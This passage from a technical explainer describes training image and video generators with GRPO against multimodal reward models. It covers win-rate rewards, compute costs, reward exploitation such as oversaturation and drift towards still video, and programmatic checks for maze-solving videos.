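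General models used as judges have nearly caught up with specialised ones, at least on images. On the full MMRB2 benchmark, MJ1 scores 77.0%, compared with 70% to 76% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Specialised models had a much larger lead in 2025, when R1-Reward scored 82.2% on the first Multimodal RewardBench and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored between 70% and 72%. Even then the lead depended on the test. On the MM-RLHF benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also count the groups of related pairs in which a model gets every pair right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for 65% of the groups, while R1-Reward did it for 54% with single responses and 67% with 15 votes. The general models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest available, so a developer choosing a judge today should test a current one on a few hundred labelled pairs before training a specialised model.

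## Using the reward model to train generators

Developers first train the reward model with GRPO. They then freeze it and run GRPO again on the image or video generator. A group now consists of several images made from one prompt. Nobody labels these images, and the reward comes from the reward model's judgments.

The GRPO formula stays the same, with denoising steps in place of tokens. A generator such as FLUX.1-dev starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. Normally the starting noise determines the image. During training, the sampler adds a little new noise along the way, so the same starting noise can lead to different images, and each step has a probability that GRPO can raise or lower.

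Every step then gets the final image's advantage, even if it contributed nothing. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) therefore adds the noise at only one randomly chosen step per prompt, so any difference in reward must come from that step.

### From verdicts to rewards

UnifiedReward-Think names the better of two images, but GRPO needs a number for each image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compare every pair in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

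win rate = number of other images it beats ÷ (G − 1)

Suppose a generator makes four images of the red bicycle and the blue door, and the reward model compares each pair, for six comparisons in total. Image A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

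UnifiedReward-Flex, the model that writes its own criteria, also names a winner on each dimension. Wang and colleagues average an image's win rates over the three fixed dimensions, turn the averages into advantages, and do the same separately for the overall win rates. The final advantage is 70% of the dimension advantage plus 30% of the overall one. Suppose A is the image with the bent wheel and B the one with the green door:

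| Image | Alignment | Visual quality | Aesthetics | Average | Overall | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1 | +0.26 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | +1.11 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 | +0.01 |
| D | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −1.38 |

The reward model ranks A higher overall, but the update reinforces B much more strongly because the average gives every dimension the same weight. The generator still receives only one number per image, not a separate signal for each dimension. A dimension that the reward model adds for a particular prompt may not appear in every comparison, so it counts only through the overall verdict.

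Including the dimensions raised scores on automatic tests. On UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow their prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 71.1 when trained on overall win rates alone, 73.4 on dimensions alone and 74.0 on the 70/30 mix. A video generator trained in the same three ways had total scores of 82.5, 82.9 and 83.1 on VBench, a set of automatic video measures.

### What the comparisons cost

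A group of eight requires 28 comparisons. At UnifiedReward-Think's 5.4 seconds per video judgment, or UnifiedReward's 0.93, one GPU that handles one judgment at a time would take:

| Group size | Method | Judgments | At 5.4 seconds | At 0.93 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every pair | 28 | 151 s | 26 s |
| 8 | Each item alone | 8 | 43 s | 7 s |
| 16 | Every pair | 120 | 648 s | 112 s |
| 16 | Each item alone | 16 | 86 s | 15 s |

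The rows for single items are probably too high, because one video has half as many frames to process as a pair.

Batching reduces the waiting time a lot. Wang and colleagues ran the reward model for Pref-GRPO on four H800 GPUs, with software that handles many requests at once. Four groups of eight images needed 112 comparisons, which took seven seconds. Each comparison therefore took a quarter of a GPU-second, about a twentieth of the 5.4 seconds, although part of the difference comes from judging images instead of videos and from faster hardware. Scoring the same 32 images separately with UnifiedReward took three seconds. With groups of 16, comparing pairs took 22 seconds and scoring images separately took five.

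The count of 112 also means the reward model judged each pair in only one order. Position bias should do less harm here than in a benchmark, because the first image in a group is no different on average from the last. The bias makes the win rates noisier but doesn't push the generator in any particular direction.

Generating the images takes most of the time in any case. In the UnifiedReward-Flex experiments, a training step for FLUX.1-dev took 102 seconds with PickScore, a fast scoring model, 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 143 with UnifiedReward-Flex. For Wan2.1, a 14B video generator, a step took 285 seconds with VideoReward, 328 with UnifiedReward-Think and 336 with UnifiedReward-Flex. The reasoning reward models made each step 15% to 40% longer. The groups were small (nine images or six short, low-resolution videos), and the number of comparisons rises roughly with the square of the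 group size.

Shorter reasoning traces would save more compute. UnifiedReward-Think is almost as accurate without a trace, so a developer could try training a generator on its direct answers before using full traces.

### Effects on the generators

Pref-GRPO's main experiment trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with different rewards. The results are all automatic scores:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
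|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| UnifiedReward-Think win rates | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

HPSv2 is an older scoring model, and GenEval tests things like object counts, colours and positions. Compared with UnifiedReward scores, UnifiedReward-Think produced the largest gains in rendering written text (34.4 to 47.1) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1).

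Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and replacing UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think added another 5.1. UnifiedReward-Think reasons, but it also compares two images directly and has had more training, and the table doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the other two.

UniGenBench has 600 prompts, each with one to five requirements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether an image meets each one. Gemini matched the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 sampled decisions. People didn't rate the generators themselves.

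The UnifiedReward-Flex experiments used a different UniGenBench judge, built on Qwen3-VL. On that version, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 59.4 to 68.9 after training with UnifiedReward-Think and to 74.0 with UnifiedReward-Flex. UnifiedReward-Flex also comes from the Qwen3-VL family, so it and the judge may make some of the same errors. The training prompts also came from an extended version of UniGenBench. On GenEval and T2I-CompBench, where neither problem applies, UnifiedReward-Flex led UnifiedReward-Think by only 1.4 and 1.3 points.

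DeScore, which reasons about a video and then scores it with a separate layer, also improved a generator. Wang and colleagues used it to train Wan-2.1-1.3B, a small video generator, on 10,000 prompts. The VBench aesthetic score rose from 0.547 to 0.645 with GRPO and to 0.615 with DPO. They didn't train the generator with any other reward model, so the gain can't be attributed to reasoning or to the separate scoring layer. DeScore judges only how well a video matches its prompt, but the five reported measures cover consistency, appearance and amount of movement. The evidence for better prompt alignment is a few example videos.

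Fewer papers report human ratings of the trained generators. Wu and colleagues reported such ratings for RewardDance, but their reward model gave its score before writing any reasons.

### When scores rise and quality falls

A generator can raise its reward by exploiting a weakness in the reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev to maximise HPSv2 scores, the scores kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

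Automatic quality scores can miss this problem. The generator trained on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images but still beat the untrained one on all four quality scores in the paper. Better scores alone therefore wouldn't show that Pref-GRPO avoids the problem, so the main evidence is its example images.

The paper attributes the problem to what it calls an illusory advantage. Suppose four images score 3.43, 3.42, 3.41 and 3.40. These differences may mean nothing, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation of 0.011, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A tiny bias towards dark images then has as much influence as a real difference in quality.

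Win rates don't remove this amplification. The advantages in the bicycle example were the same, and they would be the same for four nearly identical images if the judge ranked them consistently. As the paper claims, win rates are more spread out than scores, but GRPO divides by that spread too. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, one unusually high score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while the top image in a complete ranking gets 1.53.

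The experiment is more convincing than the explanation. Turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates substantially reduced the dark drift, even though the reward model stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of UnifiedReward-Think's verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random errors largely cancel out over many groups, and this test didn't include the kind that a generator exploits, which always go in the same direction.

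*LongCat-Video Technical Report* deals with closely spaced scores more directly, by dividing every group's scores by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. If that deviation is 0.2, the advantage of the top image in the example falls from 1.34 to 0.075. This method works only with scores, because win rates discard the size of the differences between images. *Pref-GRPO* objects that smaller updates push the generator towards the same unreliable scores, only more slowly.

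LongCat-Video also combines several rewards. When the team trained it only with HPSv3, a newer relative of HPSv2 that scores individual frames, the videos became nearly still. The team added a motion reward to counteract this, and another reward for prompt alignment. They calculate a separate advantage for each reward, then add the advantages using fixed weights. The motion model gave higher scores to videos with certain colours, so the team trained and ran it on greyscale video.

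Combining several rewards helps only where one gives low scores to flaws that another scores highly. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, combining HPSv2 with a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, reduced the oversaturation but didn't eliminate it.

### Checks written for one task

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to show a ball travelling through a maze. They first asked Qwen2.5-VL whether each video solved the maze. The generator learned to show the ball moving smoothly along wrong paths, and the model gave these videos high scores.

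Their replacement tracks the ball and compares its path with the correct one:

r = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × share of the path correct before the first mistake + 0.2 × maze unchanged

If the ball follows the first six of ten steps correctly and the maze stays intact, the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. The 0.2 rewards keeping the maze intact, because the generator could otherwise improve the path by removing a wall halfway through the video.

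Compared with supervised training alone, this reward raised the share of perfect paths from 65.3% to 94.4% in 3D mazes and from 38.9% to 90.3% in mazes with traps. In irregular mazes, the share fell from 56.9% to 47.9%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the score for keeping the maze intact fell from 94.1% to 73.0%, so the check may have left a loophole there despite the term meant to close it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that checks like these are more reliable than multimodal reward models. Their evidence supports this for mazes, where a path is either right or wrong, but the judge they tested was a prompted general-purpose model, not a reward model trained on human preferences. They also acknowledge that the method needs a clear definition of success, so a program could check the colour of the blue door but couldn't determine whether people would mind the bent wheel more.

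### Whether reasoning makes exploitation harder

None of these experiments trains generators with two reward models that differ only in whether they reason. The closest comparison for images is between UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think in Pref-GRPO, but converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates already reduced the drift toward darker images without any reasoning.

In the UnifiedReward-Flex video experiments, the original Wan2.1 generator scored 58.6 on VBench's measure of how much movement a video contains. Training it with VideoReward, which doesn't reason, lowered the score to 41.6, a drift towards stillness like the one in LongCat-Video. Training with UnifiedReward-Think left the score almost unchanged at 58.3, and training with UnifiedReward-Flex raised it to 70.8. This suggests that reasoning may help preserve movement, but VideoReward is also smaller, was trained on different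 data and scores each video alone, and any of these differences could explain the loss of movement.
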